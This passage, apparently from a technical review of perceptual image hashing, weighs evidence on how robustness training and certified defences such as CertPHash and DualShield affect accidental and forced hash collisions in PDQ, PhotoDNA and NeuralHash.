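Training can still make a hash too tolerant well before geometry forces it to be, as Sun and colleagues' collision tests show. They compared 2,000 pairs of unrelated photographs under each of eight hashes. Without the defence, six of the hashes matched at most 0.15 per cent of the pairs. Of the other two, both CertPHash networks, the one based on PhotoDNA matched 5.9 per cent and the one based on PDQ matched all 2,000. With smoothing, the PDQ network also resisted every attack and received the maximum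 certified radius for every pair, but these scores are worthless because it matched every unrelated pair as well.

This may not be a fair test of CertPHash. Yang and colleagues trained their PDQ-based network on handwritten digits, and if Sun and colleagues used that version, they tested a network that had not been trained on photographs. They also applied the same match threshold to all eight hashes instead of using the thresholds CertPHash was designed for.

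Yang and colleagues' own experiments are better evidence. When they removed the collision term from the training loss, false matches rose sharply, and even a small weight on that term reduced them again. False matches also increased slightly when the network had to resist larger changes. When training applied up to five edits in a row to a picture, the false-match rate reached 4 to 10 per cent, probably because the network had begun to give different pictures similar hashes. Tramèr and colleagues' concern is therefore justified, but a designer can reduce the problem by penalising collisions during training. Forced collisions, however, became harder to produce when the network was trained against larger changes. Training against changes of eight steps instead of one cut the attack's success rate from 37 to 19 per cent, presumably because the attacker then had to change the picture more.

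DualShield left the collision rate almost unchanged for most hashes, including NeuralHash, which had no collisions with or without it. But the test used only 2,000 pairs, so the true rate could still be as high as about one in 670. At that rate, a picture compared with a million stored ones would match about 1,500 of them by accident. The test also used a looser threshold than Apple's, counting two NeuralHashes as a match if up to 19 of their 96 bits differed. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel needed 20 billion pairs of portraits to find 12 exact collisions in NeuralHash, so a test of DualShield's effect on accidental matches would have to be millions of times larger than this one.
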